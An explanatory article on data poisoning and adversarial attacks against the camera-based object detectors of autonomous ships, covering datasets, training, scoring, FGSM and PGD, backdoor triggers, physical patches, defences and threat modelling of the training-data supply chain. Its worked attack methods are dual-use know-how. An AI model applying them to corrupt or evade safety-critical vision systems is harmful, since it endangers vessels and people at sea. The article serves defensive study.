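# Data Poisoning of Vision Classifiers for Autonomous Ships

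## How a ship's vision model is built and measured

An autonomous ship uses cameras, among other sensors, to detect what is on the water around it. A computer model finds the objects in each video frame and labels each one, for example as a boat, ferry, buoy or kayak. Suppose a small motorboat is approaching a cargo ship near a harbour where ferries also cross. The cargo ship's collision-avoidance system uses the motorboat's label and position to predict where it will go, and to decide how much room to leave it and whether to alert a human operator. A ferry on its usual crossing needs only a normal passing distance, but a small boat that keeps heading for the hull may have a careless skipper or pirates aboard. *Vulnerability of Clean-Label Poisoning Attack for Object Detection* (Lee and Lee, 2023) describes an attack scenario in which the model mistakes a pirate's boat for a ferry.

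A model can make that mistake by accident or because somebody tampered with its training data. Data poisoning means deliberately changing training images, labels or both so that the trained model errs (a test-time attack, by contrast, changes the input to a finished model). How developers build and score such a model determines where poison can get in and whether an accuracy figure would reveal it.

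### Ships, crews and sensors in 2026

How much hangs on the camera's answer depends on who else is keeping watch. PortNews' *IMO MASS Code takes effect as autonomous shipping framework moves toward mandatory rules* (2026) lists four degrees of automation:

1. automated processes, with seafarers on board;
2. remote control, with seafarers on board who can take over;
3. remote control, with nobody on board;
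4. full autonomy, where the ship's operating system makes the decisions.

The list is part of the MASS Code, the safety rules for "maritime autonomous surface ships" set by the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping. According to the IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), the Code took effect for cargo ships on 1 July 2026 as a voluntary instrument, and a binding version should follow in 2032. The IMO also says that few ships yet sail without a crew or under remote control. The Maritime Executive's *Polaris Evaluates "Unmanned Bridge" for Open-Ocean Navigation* notes that most of the recent ventures in AI navigation aim to assist the officers on the bridge. Small craft are further along. Reiner (2026), in *Autonomy Offshore*, describes uncrewed vessels that already survey seabeds, inspect pipelines and monitor wind farms.

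In most cases a person can still overrule the model, at least while the radio link holds. In *A Red Teaming Framework for Securing AI in Maritime Autonomous Systems*, Walter, Barrett and Tam (2023) worked with the Bauza, an uncrewed experimental vessel of the Royal Navy and the University of Plymouth, which operators steer by satellite. Satellite links drop out, sometimes often and for long periods. The vessel must then either drift or carry on with no operator in control. If it carries on, nobody ashore can correct the model when it misidentifies a boat.

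Ships rarely rely on cameras alone. *The MASS Code* (Ramidi, 2026) notes that a remotely operated ship may also have radar and lidar, which measures distance by laser. Some small vessels add thermal cameras. Larger ships broadcast their identity and position by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), but *Maritime vision datasets for autonomous navigation* (Jungbauer, Huang and Mayer, 2025) reports that small and medium-sized craft typically escape AIS monitoring. Radar can detect an object and measure how fast it is approaching, but the camera is often the best sensor on board for identifying the type of small craft. This makes it hard to check the camera's classification of the boat in the example against other sensors.

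### Classifiers and detectors

A classifier takes an image and returns a name for it, usually with a score between 0 and 1 for each possible name. Layers of arithmetic turn the pixels into a long list of numbers, and a final layer turns that list into the scores. Researchers call the space of these lists the feature space. Two images that are close together in feature space get the same name, even if they look different to a person.

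Besides water and sky, a picture of the sea usually contains several ships of very different sizes. A detector therefore returns a box, a name and a confidence score for each object it finds. Older detectors of the R-CNN family work in two stages, first proposing regions and then naming what is in them. YOLO ("You Only Look Once") is faster because it places the boxes and names their contents in a single pass. *Object Detection and Classification Based on YOLO-V5 with Improved Maritime Dataset* (Kim, Kim, Park and colleagues, 2022) uses the fifth version of YOLO for its speed, since a ship needs answers in real time.

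A detector can therefore fail in more ways than a classifier. It may miss a boat, put the box in the wrong place, or place the box correctly but mislabel the boat, for example as a ferry. Ship studies mostly test attacks on detectors, whereas much of the wider literature tests them on classifiers using small, low-resolution images, a practice Walter and colleagues criticize. Results for one type of model don't necessarily apply to the other.

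### Collecting and labelling the images

Developers first need footage, and research on ships often uses the Singapore Maritime Dataset (SMD). Of the 25 public datasets that Jungbauer and colleagues compared, SMD and its corrected version, SMD-Plus, are the most cited of their periods. SMD contains 40 clips filmed from the shore, 11 from moving vessels and 30 in near-infrared. The footage shows Singapore's waters between July 2015 and May 2016, in clear weather, haze and rain, from before sunrise until after dark.

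Someone then has to label the data. For SMD, student volunteers drew a box around each object and picked one of ten names for it. Kim and colleagues later found that some boxes included too much background or cut off part of the ship, and that near-identical craft had different names. They tightened the boxes, merged "speed boat" into "boat", dropped two classes and corrected many of the remaining labels. Lee and Lee used the corrected counts in their poisoning study.

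| Class | Objects in SMD | Objects in SMD-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Vessel/ship | 117,436 | 125,872 |
| Boat (with speed boat) | 9,460 | 14,021 |
| Ferry | 8,588 | 3,431 |
| Kayak | 4,308 | 3,798 |
| Buoy | 3,065 | 3,657 |
| Sailboat | 1,926 | 1,926 |
| Others | 12,564 | 24,993 |
| Flying bird and plane | 650 | removed |
| Swimming person | 0 | removed |

The ferry class shrank by 60 per cent, apparently in large part because Kim and colleagues reserved the label for ships that can carry many passengers and relabelled smaller craft as boats. (Jungbauer and colleagues write that the correction merged ferries into boats, but ferry remains one of the seven classes.) Honest volunteers had mixed up boats and ferries on a large scale without any attacker involved, so a wrong boat or ferry label in a ship dataset is weak evidence of poisoning on its own.

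The counts are also much higher than the number of different ships, because a ship that stays in view for 500 video frames adds 500 to the total. One clip in SMD-Plus contains 505 ferry objects and 5,555 vessel objects. The second number is eleven times the first, so the clip very likely shows one ferry and eleven ships, counted repeatedly. All 3,431 ferry objects come from ten clips, so there may not be many more than ten different ferries.

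### Splitting, training and retraining

Before training, developers divide the images into a training set that the model learns from, a validation set for comparing settings, and a test set for the final score. Video has to be divided by whole clips, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical and a model trained on frame 100 and tested on frame 101 will score better than it would on new footage. Kim and colleagues put 37 clips into training and 14 into testing, but rare classes still appear in very few clips. The kayaks in the test set all come from one clip. Those in the training set all come from one other, so whoever supplies that training clip determines everything the model learns about kayaks from this dataset.

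Most developers take a network already trained on a large general collection, such as COCO, a public set of everyday photographs, and train it further on ship images. This further training is called fine-tuning. It starts from the network's existing parameters, or weights, which are the millions of adjustable numbers that determine how the network turns pixels into boxes and names. Starting from these weights helps because a network trained only on a small dataset tends to memorise it and then do badly on new scenes.

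Training changes the parameters in small steps. Each step begins with the loss, a number for how wrong the model's current answers are. For naming, a common choice is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the name on the label. If the label is "ferry" and the model gives ferry a probability of 0.2, the loss is 1.61; at 0.9 it is only 0.11. (A detector's loss has further terms for misplaced boxes and for missed or imaginary objects.) The gradient of the loss shows, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter grew a little. So the training program moves every parameter a short way in the opposite direction:

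θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for all the parameters, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient and η for the learning rate, which sets the step length. Kim and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.01, eight images per step, and momentum, which makes each step keep part of the previous step's direction.

This calculation assumes that every label is correct. If a picture of a boat is labeled "ferry", the step that lowers the loss makes the model more likely to classify similar boats as ferries, even if the label is wrong by mistake or through sabotage.

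Developers usually also flip, rotate and recolour the images during training. Kim and colleagues added copies of objects to other training frames, with rare classes the most likely to be chosen. Based on the dataset's overall counts, their formula is about 65 times as likely to choose the sailboat class as the vessel class. This helps the model learn rare classes, but it would presumably copy a tampered rare object just as readily.

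When the developers are satisfied with the test score, they freeze the parameters and install the model on the ship. It then processes live video without learning from it. New harbours, cameras and weather will expose weaknesses, so the developers gather more footage, label it and train the model again. Each round adds images to the dataset, including some from new suppliers.

### What the scores measure

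This example uses an invented test with 1,000 objects and ignores the boxes for now. Each row shows what the objects are and how the model classified them.

| True class | Read as ship | Read as boat | Read as ferry | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship (900) | 890 | 10 | 0 | 98.9% | 99.1% |
| Boat (80) | 6 | 72 | 2 | 90.0% | 76.6% |
| Ferry (20) | 2 | 12 | 6 | 30.0% | 75.0% |

Accuracy is the share of all objects that the model labels correctly, here 890 + 72 + 6 out of 1,000, or 96.8 per cent. Recall is the share of objects in one class that the model labels correctly. For ferries it is 6 out of 20, or 30 per cent. Precision is the share of objects given a certain label that belong to that class. The model labelled eight objects as ferries and six of them were, so its precision for ferries is 75 per cent.

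High overall accuracy can hide errors in rare classes. This model is 96.8 per cent accurate, yet it misnames 14 of 20 ferries. If it classified all 80 boats as ferries, its accuracy would still be 89.6 per cent, because ships make up nine tenths of the test. SMD-Plus is nearly as unbalanced, with vessels and ships making up 71 per cent of its objects and ferries 2 per cent. A model that misnamed every ferry in SMD-Plus but named everything else correctly would score 98.1 per cent.

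To score a detector, the scorer must first decide whether a predicted box counts as a hit. The usual test is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area that the predicted box and the true box share, divided by the area that they cover together. A common threshold is 0.5. The same error in position lowers IoU more for small objects. If the predicted box is the right size but ten pixels too far to one side, the IoU is still 0.90 for a box 200 pixels wide and 100 high, but it falls to 0.33, a miss, for a distant boat 20 pixels wide and 10 high.

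Average precision then summarizes the detector's performance on one class. The scorer ranks all the boxes labeled with that class by confidence and calculates the precision at each correct box. Say the test images contain four ferries and the detector's ranked ferry boxes are right, right, wrong, right, wrong. Precision at the three correct boxes is 1, 1 and 3/4, and the ferry it missed counts as 0. In the simplest version, average precision is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) / 4, or about 0.69. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of this figure over all classes. Papers write mAP(0.5) when the IoU threshold is 0.5, and mAP(0.5:0.95) when they average over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

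mAP hides less than accuracy does because it gives a kayak class the same weight as a vessel class at least thirty times its size, but it still hides a lot. Before the pasted copies were added, the largest YOLOv5 model that Kim and colleagues tested on SMD-Plus reached an mAP(0.5) of 0.574. Its scores included 0.846 for vessels, 0.673 for ferries, 0.571 for boats and 0.012 for kayaks, so it practically could not recognise a kayak. Pasting in extra copies raised the kayak score to 0.232 but the overall score only to 0.615. Sailboats scored 0.995, but all the test sailboats come from one clip, so that score is weak evidence of how well the model detects sailboats in general.

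The same type of model scored 0.878 when it only had to find objects and not name them. Part of the gap comes from the averaging, since rare classes no longer lower the score, but much of the difficulty lies in the naming. The pirate in Lee and Lee's scenario needs to corrupt that naming. The detector in Lee and Lee's study has a much better overall mAP of 0.858, with 0.937 for boats, but it still found fewer than half of the kayaks.

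Per-class scores reveal failures like these if they are reported. They are much less useful against an attacker who wants the model to misread one particular boat on one particular approach. In the invented test above, that boat is one object in 1,000, and misclassifying it would lower accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point.

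## How training-stage attacks differ from test-time attacks

A test-time attack changes what a ship's camera sees without changing the model. For example, a painted panel on a boat's hull might make the ship mistake the boat for a ferry. A training-stage attack changes what the model learns, so mislabelled boats in the training set might cause the same error without any disguise on the attacker's boat. Although the wrong label is the same in both cases, the attacks require different access, leave different evidence and need different repairs.

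### The NIST taxonomy

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out the current taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sorts attacks by the stage of learning and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. At the training stage, an attacker might control part of the data, its labels, the model's parameters or the training code, and NIST classes attacks that use any of these as poisoning. Test-time attacks happen at the deployment stage, and NIST calls them evasion.

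The goals that matter for mislabelled boats are availability and integrity. An availability attack makes the model too unreliable to use, while an integrity attack makes it produce errors that suit the attacker. The numbers in the last column are NIST's identifiers, which all begin with "NISTAML".

| Attack | Effect | Goal | What the attacker must control | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-time attack | The model errs on an altered input | Integrity | Inputs to the finished model | .022 |
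| Indiscriminate poisoning | Accuracy falls across all inputs or a whole class | Availability | Part of the training data | .013 |
| Targeted poisoning | The model misreads one chosen object or scene | Integrity | Part of the training data | .024 |
| Clean-label poisoning | Either of the two above, with labels that look correct | Either | Training images but not their labels | .012 |
| Backdoor | The model errs only when a chosen pattern, the trigger, is in view | Integrity | Part of the training data, and later inputs | .023 |

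NIST classifies attackers by how much they know. White-box attackers know everything about the model and its training data, while black-box attackers can at most send the model images and read its outputs. Few real attackers have white-box knowledge, but researchers assume it because it gives the worst case, and the formulas below do too.

### A small change to one image

Suppose the model is finished and its parameters, θ, stay fixed. The attacker has an image x, which is a list of numbers with one entry for each colour channel of each pixel, and knows its correct label y. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, describe the attacker's task as a maximisation. With a limit on each pixel value, it reads:

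maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over δ, subject to −ε ≤ δᵢ ≤ ε for every i

L is the same loss that training lowers, for example −ln *p*. The attacker adds δ to the image, which changes the i-th pixel value by δᵢ. The perturbation budget ε is the most that any pixel value may change. A budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale is about 0.031 on the 0-to-1 scale, and people usually don't notice changes that small. A higher loss makes the correct name less likely, but that name may still have the highest probability. An attacker who wants a particular wrong name, such as "ferry", can instead minimise L(θ, x + δ, "ferry").

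Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found a cheap approximate solution, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It treats the loss as a straight-line function of the pixels near x:

L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

Here n is the number of pixel values, and gᵢ is how fast the loss rises as the i-th of them grows. Together the gᵢ form ∇ₓL, the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. (Training uses the gradient with respect to the parameters, and the same software computes both.) Each δᵢ appears in only one term, so the attacker can deal with the pixels one at a time. Where gᵢ is positive, the best choice is +ε, and where it is negative, the best choice is −ε. This gives the whole attack in one step:

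δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The predicted rise in the loss is ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|). This sum can be very large because images contain so many numbers. A colour image 640 pixels square has 1,228,800 of them. If the average size of the slopes were only 0.0001 (an invented figure), a budget of 8/255 would raise the loss by about 3.9. A model that had given "boat" a probability of 0.9 would then give it less than 0.02. The effects of random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, which is why a model can cope well with camera noise and still fail against FGSM.

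For logistic regression, a simple model with a straight boundary between two classes, FGSM finds the most damaging change within the budget exactly. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM raised its error rate from 1.6 to 99 per cent. The budget was large, at 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale, but a person can still read the digits.

Their argument that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly has not held up well. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that a network's response bends more often along the FGSM direction than along a random one. FGSM still works as an attack, but its straight-line estimate gets less reliable the further the attacker moves from the original image.

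So an attacker can take smaller steps and recalculate the gradient after each. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, call this the basic iterative method (BIM):

x₀ = x, then xₖ₊₁ = clip(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₖ, y)))

The subscript k counts the steps and α is the step size. "Clip" keeps each pixel value within ε of the original image and inside the valid range. Kurakin and colleagues used a step of 1 on the 0-to-255 scale, with ten steps for a budget of 8. They tested both methods on 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection. FGSM halved their classifier's accuracy at a budget of 2, but bigger budgets did little more damage until about 32. BIM did more damage than FGSM at every budget below 48, because its finer changes cause errors without covering the picture in noise.

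Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses the same update, where "projected" refers to the clipping. Attackers usually run it from several random points within the budget and keep the most damaging result. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starts on each of several test images and found that the final losses for each image were close together. They took this as evidence that an attacker who relies on gradients is unlikely to do much better than PGD, though they could not rule out rare, more damaging changes that their search missed.

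### Choosing what the model learns from

A poisoner also wants a high score on some measure of damage, but can't touch the parameters or the final image. The poisoner can only choose training data, and the developer's training run then determines the parameters. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, whose framework inspired NIST's division of poisoning attacks, treat this as a bilevel problem, meaning one optimisation inside another:

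maximise A(θ\*) over P, where θ\* is the θ that minimises L(θ, D ∪ P)

D is the set of clean training samples and P is the set of poisoned ones. The developer's full training set is D ∪ P, and L(θ, D ∪ P) is the total loss over it. Training produces the parameters θ\*, and A is the attacker's score for the resulting model. The attacker may control only a certain share of the training set (the poison rate), may have to keep each poisoned image within a budget ε of a real one, and may be unable to choose the labels.

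The type of poisoning depends on A. For indiscriminate poisoning, A is the model's loss on clean, correctly labeled images, so the attacker gains whenever the model gets worse. For targeted poisoning, A can be −L(θ\*, x_t, "ferry"), where x_t is a picture of the boat that the attacker wants the model to misclassify. A is then highest when the model assigns all its probability to "ferry". The attacker may add a penalty for lost accuracy on other images so that the developer sees nothing wrong.

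This problem is much harder to solve than the test-time one. To score a single choice of P exactly, the attacker would have to train the whole model, and then train it again after each change to P. Attackers therefore use shortcuts, and most run them on a surrogate, a model of their own that they hope resembles the developer's.

### One boat, two attacks

Suppose a simple model classifies vessels by a single number, such as apparent length on an arbitrary scale. Its training set contains four boats with values 1, 2, 2 and 3, and four ferries with values 5, 6, 6 and 7. The model stores the mean of each class, 2 for boats and 6 for ferries, and assigns each new object to the class with the nearer mean. The boundary is therefore at 4, so the model correctly classifies a boat with a value of 3.5.

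A test-time attacker has to raise that boat's value from 3.5 to above 4. The loss rises as the value moves towards the ferries, so FGSM adds ε and succeeds if ε is more than 0.5. The boundary stays at 4, so the model will correctly classify the next unaltered boat with a value of 3.5.

A poisoner instead adds two training points with a value of 1 and the label "ferry". The ferry mean falls to (5 + 6 + 6 + 7 + 1 + 1) / 6, or 4.33, and the boundary falls to (2 + 4.33) / 2, or 3.17. The model now classifies the untouched boat at 3.5 as a ferry, along with any other boat between 3.17 and 4. It still classifies all eight original points correctly, so a developer who tested it on them would measure 100 per cent accuracy.

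This case is small enough to solve the bilevel problem by trial and error. One such point puts the boundary at exactly 3.5, which produces a tie. Three put it at 2.93, so the model misclassifies the training boat at 3 and the test score drops to seven out of eight. Two is the only number that makes the attack succeed without lowering the score. An attacker limited to correct labels and values within each class's existing range would need at least nine points, for example four boats at 1 and five ferries at 5. Vassilev and colleagues note that clean-label backdoor attacks typically need more poisoned samples.

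The example exaggerates some things. Two points out of ten is a poison rate of 20 per cent, which is very high. The model also has only one boundary to move, so both poisoned points end up on the boat side of it, contrary to their false labels. A developer who scored the model on its own training data would notice two errors. Poisoning is harder to detect in deep networks. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* that these networks have enough capacity to memorise poisoned samples with little loss of accuracy on clean ones. A network could learn the false labels as well as the true ones, and make errors only in a small region around the chosen boat.

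### Access, duration and repair

| | Test-time attack | Data poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker alters | The image, or the object in front of the camera | Training images, labels or both |
| When | After installation, each time the attacker wants an error | Before or during training |
| Access needed | The camera's view or its video feed, plus the model's parameters, its answers or a similar model | A way to get samples or labels into the training set; stronger attacks also need knowledge of the model or a similar one |
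| How long the effect lasts | As long as the altered input reaches the model | Until the developer replaces or repairs the model |
| How many ships share it | Those that receive the altered input | Potentially every ship that runs the model |
| Does a clean test set show it? | No, because the model hasn't changed | Usually for indiscriminate poisoning, often not for targeted poisoning or backdoors |
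| What repairs it | Removing the altered input; training a more resistant model to prevent a repeat | Removing the poison and retraining from clean weights, or returning to an earlier clean model |

A test-time attacker can use gradients without having the model's parameters. They can train a substitute model, run PGD on it, and hope that the resulting image also fools the real model. They can also query the real model and adjust the image based on its outputs, which Vassilev and colleagues say typically takes fewer than 1,000 queries with recent techniques. An attacker probably can't send 1,000 images to a passing ship, but might buy the product it uses and query that.

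A test-time attacker can look at the situation and then choose an alteration. A targeted poisoner must choose a boat before the developer trains the model and predict roughly how that boat will look when a ship encounters it. Cinà and colleagues found that some attacks depend on such advance knowledge, and they would not expect an attack built for one test image to work on others, even in the same class. But once a poisoning attack has succeeded, it needs no further effort. Every ship that installs the model has the fault, although a targeted fault only matters to a ship that meets the chosen boat.

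Test-time attacks can also affect several ships. A pattern on a boat's hull may fool every vessel that passes if they all run the same model. But the pattern travels with the boat, and anyone who becomes suspicious can photograph it. A poisoned training image may be harder to find because it can be stored in an archive on shore among tens of thousands of others.

### Backdoors and patches

A backdoor belongs in both columns of the table. The attacker first poisons the training set so that the model associates a trigger with a wrong label, then shows the trigger to the finished model. Vassilev and colleagues describe backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and testing data. (An attacker who runs the training for the developer can also plant one through the code.)

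The boat and ferry model can show why both parts are necessary. Here it has a second feature, which is 4 if the hull has an orange panel and 0 if it doesn't. None of the eight original vessels has a panel. The attacker adds two boats with a length value of 2, an orange panel and the label "ferry". The boat mean stays at length 2, panel 0, but the ferry mean moves to length 4.67, panel 1.33. The table gives the distance from the boat at 3.5 to each class mean, and the model picks the class with the nearer mean.

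| Training set | Panel on the boat? | Distance to boat mean | Distance to ferry mean | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | No | 1.50 | 2.50 | Boat |
| Clean | Yes | 4.27 | 4.72 | Boat |
| Poisoned | No | 1.50 | 1.77 | Boat |
| Poisoned | Yes | 4.27 | 2.91 | Ferry |

The poisoned model also classifies all eight original vessels correctly, so only a test image with an orange panel could reveal the backdoor. The test set is unlikely to contain such an image unless the developer knows the trigger.

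A physical patch needs no access to the training set. It is a printed or painted pattern that exploits weaknesses the model already has, which makes it a purely test-time attack. The mathematics changes slightly, because the attacker can alter a few pixels as much as paint allows but can't reach the rest of the image. The pattern also has to work from more than one distance and angle. If q is the pattern and t(x, q) is how the painted boat looks in one particular view t, the attacker's problem becomes:

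maximise the average of L(θ, t(x, q), y) over many views t, by choosing q

Vassilev and colleagues describe one such attack that used black and white stickers to fool a road-sign classifier. They consider object detectors harder to fool than classifiers because the patch must work across several boxes of different sizes. *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness* (Walter, Barrett and Tam, 2025) cites three studies that developed patches to hide ships from detection models.

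The average over views accounts for the distortion that cameras introduce, and the evidence on how much this distortion matters is mixed. Kurakin and colleagues printed digitally altered images, photographed them with a phone under indoor light, and found that their classifier still misread a large fraction of them. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) describes a similar experiment with budgets from 2 to 16 out of 255, in which printing destroyed the effect of ordinary FGSM and PGD changes. When the attack accounted for the printer and camera, accuracy fell to zero in many cases. Neither experiment tested conditions like those of photographing a wet hull from several hundred metres away. Walter and colleagues, in their work on the Bauza, warn that changing light, reflections and other vessels strongly affect how well attacks work at sea.

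Real attackers may not use gradients. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of 4,600 samples that a commercial detector for phishing websites had marked as uncertain. The study identified 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made by simple means such as cropping, masking and blurring. An attacker at sea might similarly cover a ship's wheelhouse with a tarpaulin.

A backdoor trigger and a patch can look alike, as both may be coloured panels on a hull. But the attacker can choose almost any pattern as a trigger, even an ordinary object, because training on the poisoned data makes the model respond to it. A patch has to exploit weaknesses the model already has. Investigators can therefore check a suspicious panel by showing it to a second model trained on separate, trusted data. A backdoor trigger should have no special effect on that model, while a patch might still fool it.

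### Shared mathematics, separate defences

Both attacks use gradients, but the poisoner's gradient has an extra factor. A test-time attacker computes how the loss changes with the pixels. A poisoner computes how the parameters change with the training data and how the score A changes with the parameters, then multiplies the two. In the one-feature example, moving one of the six points labelled "ferry" by 1 moves the ferry mean by 1/6 and the boundary by 1/12. A test-time attacker changes the boat's own feature value, so a change of 1 moves the boat by 1 relative to the boundary.

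Training-stage attacks most closely resemble test-time attacks in clean-label poisoning, where the attacker often makes small changes to training images, much as PGD does to test images. One method, feature collision, alters a training image so that it is close to the chosen target image in feature space but still looks like its own class to a person. Both kinds of attack can also transfer from a surrogate to the target model. According to Vassilev and colleagues, transfer is affected in both cases by how vulnerable the target model is and how complex the surrogate is.

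The two kinds of attack still need different defences. If the developer finds and deletes the two mislabelled points in the first example, the boundary goes back to 4 and the model again classifies the untouched boat at 3.5 correctly. But cleaning the training data can't prevent a disguised boat at 4.1 from passing for a ferry. Researchers usually demonstrate FGSM and PGD on models trained on unpoisoned data.

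The main defence against test-time attacks is adversarial training, in which the developer trains on the most damaging version of each image:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over δ ]

The model learns to give the right answer even when the attacker makes the most damaging change they can to the image. Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD) to search for these changes during training. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, their model was 46 per cent accurate against their strongest attacks.

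But the formula takes the label y as given, so adversarial training protects false labels as well as true ones. In the one-feature example with the two poisoned points, suppose the developer uses adversarial training with a budget of 0.5. Each boat moves up by 0.5 and each point labelled "ferry" moves down by 0.5, since those directions raise the loss. The boat mean becomes 2.5 and the ferry mean 3.83. The boundary stays at 3.17, where the poisoner put it, and the model still classifies the boat at 3.5 as a ferry.

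The order of moves also differs. In adversarial training, the developer sets the parameters while anticipating the attacker's response, whereas in poisoning the attacker acts first and the developer then trains the model. A defence has to act at the same stage as the attack. Randomised smoothing, for example, adds random noise to many copies of an input and takes the most common answer. Vassilev and colleagues list it as a defence against test-time attacks, but they also cite a version against flipped labels, which adds noise during training instead.

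A check on the model's output could in principle catch errors from either training-stage or test-time attacks. Walter, Barrett and Tam combine the camera with other inputs such as radar and AIS, partly because they find that traditional defences often counter only one type of attack. In their tests, this reduced the loss from successful patch attacks by up to 100 per cent and from coordinated attacks on several inputs by up to 35 per cent. Combining inputs would help less with the label of a small boat, which is hard to check against other sensors.

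## Setting out the threat model for a ship's training data

A threat model is a short written description of the attacks that a developer intends to guard against. For a training set, it covers four things: the attacker's goal (the error they want the model to make), their knowledge of the model and its data, their access (which images, labels or files they can change), and their limits (how many samples they can change, and how visibly). The description needs to be specific enough for the developer to check. If it states that a labelling contractor could change 200 ferry labels, for example, the developer knows which labels to inspect and how small a change the checks must catch.

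### Goals, and what the ship would do wrong

The harm depends on how the ship uses the model's output. When the Bauza, the uncrewed vessel in Plymouth, loses its satellite link, its software keeps it going if the camera shows nothing and stops it if the camera shows any object. Walter and colleagues point out that every kind of object gets the same response. Mistaking a boat for a ferry is therefore harmless on the Bauza, but failing to detect the boat could cause a collision. On the cargo ship in the opening example, the label matters because it determines the passing distance and whether an operator gets an alert.

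| Goal | What the ship would do wrong | Would sea trials reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| General loss of accuracy | Miss or misname many objects, so that it stops for nothing or fails to give way | Very likely, unless the loss affects only a class that the trials seldom meet, such as kayaks |
| One misread object | Treat one particular boat as a ferry, leave it the wrong distance and raise no alert | Only if that boat or a close double takes part |
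| A backdoor | Misname or miss any vessel that shows the trigger | Only if somebody shows the trigger |

Longer trials only help reveal faults that occur without a trigger. If such a fault affects one encounter in 100, the chance of it not appearing in 300 encounters is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. If a fault needs a trigger that nobody displays during the trial, even 300,000 encounters won't reveal it.

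Sea trials have an advantage over tests on shore because the attacker can't edit what the ship encounters. Walter and colleagues note that randomly swapped labels would be easy to detect, because the model would score badly on the validation images. But an attacker who can change the stored training set can often change the validation and test sets too, and the score then stays high until the ship meets real vessels.

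Attackers could have several reasons to want these errors. Yoo, Jo and Cha (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Ship*, describe poisoning that makes a ship mistake a threat for something safe and let it approach. Walter and colleagues imagine an attacker who waits until an autonomous vessel reaches a port entrance or a narrow channel, then causes a collision that closes it. To show the possible scale, they cite an estimate that the accidental grounding of the Ever Given in the Suez Canal led to about $54 billion in lost trade.

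### What an attacker would know

Much of a ship's vision model may be built from public components. The Bauza's detector uses YOLOv8, whose code is public, but the detector's developers did not release the trained model or the training images. An attacker with only the public code could train a surrogate model on the SMD-Plus dataset and use it to prepare the poisoned data.

Such poison may transfer poorly to a network unlike the attacker's. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, repeated several published attacks on image classifiers. Three succeeded in 69 to 92 per cent of trials in their original set-ups, but in under 20 per cent against a network of a different design. All three depend on matching images in feature space, so they work less well when the developer's network has a different feature space from the attacker's.

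Other attacks require much less knowledge and access. *CBV* (2026), a paper on models that combine images and text, describes an attacker who knows nothing about the victim's model or training procedure and can only publish a poisoned dataset. A developer therefore shouldn't rely mainly on keeping the network secret.

### Who can write to the data

The easiest way to work out access is to follow the images from their source to the finished model and ask at each point who can change something. The last column of the table describes the Bauza's situation when Walter and colleagues assessed it in 2023.

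| Point in the supply chain | Who can write there | What they can change | The Bauza in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scraped images | Whoever controls the web pages | Images, sometimes captions | In use |
| Public datasets | The publisher and whoever hosts the copy | Images and labels | None reported |
| Outside annotators | The contractor's staff | Labels and boxes | None; no third party labelled the data |
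| Cloud storage | Staff, the provider and anyone who gets into an account | Everything, including the test set | In use for training |
| Pretrained weights | The publisher, and anyone who poisoned the data behind them | The model's starting parameters | In use (YOLOv8) |
| Footage from the fleet | Anyone who sails past a camera, and anyone who handles the files | Scenes, and possibly files | Developers collected some data themselves; no routine return reported |

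Scraped images are the entry point that researchers have examined most closely. By 2023 hundreds of papers had assumed that an attacker could get samples into a dataset. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) investigated whether this was true in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. The image at an address can change after the curator has checked it, for instance because the site's domain lapsed and somebody else bought it.

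Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million captioned images. They poisoned only their own copy, replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025 per cent of the total. A model trained on that copy misnamed a chosen picture in 60 per cent of attempts, even though the attacker couldn't alter the captions. They warned the maintainers of ten datasets, six of which have since adopted integrity checks, but three others released in 2023 had none.

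A ship dataset that comes as one fixed archive doesn't have this weakness, but a developer may start from weights trained on a collection that does. Walter and colleagues cite research in which further training on new images failed to remove a backdoor from such weights.

Fleet footage is unusual because people can contribute to it without an account or password. Any skipper can sail a boat past a ship's camera, with or without an odd pattern on the hull. Schwarzschild and colleagues note that many developers build datasets from whatever their systems receive, with nothing to keep malicious contributors out. The skipper can't choose the label, though, so this access alone suits clean-label poisoning better than mislabelling. This access becomes more dangerous if the old model suggests labels for the new footage and annotators only skim them, because the old model's errors could then pass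 into the next training set.

### What the Plymouth team found

The table leaves out some of the Bauza's weak points. Walter and colleagues found no defences against attacks on the AI, no policy or risk assessment that covered them, and little logging. The vision module ran on common open-source software with known flaws. Fixes were available for most of these flaws, and many would not have affected the finished model, but the station's software records didn't include the module, which made it harder to keep up to date. The vessel also had few sensors, and few types of sensor, that could check the camera.

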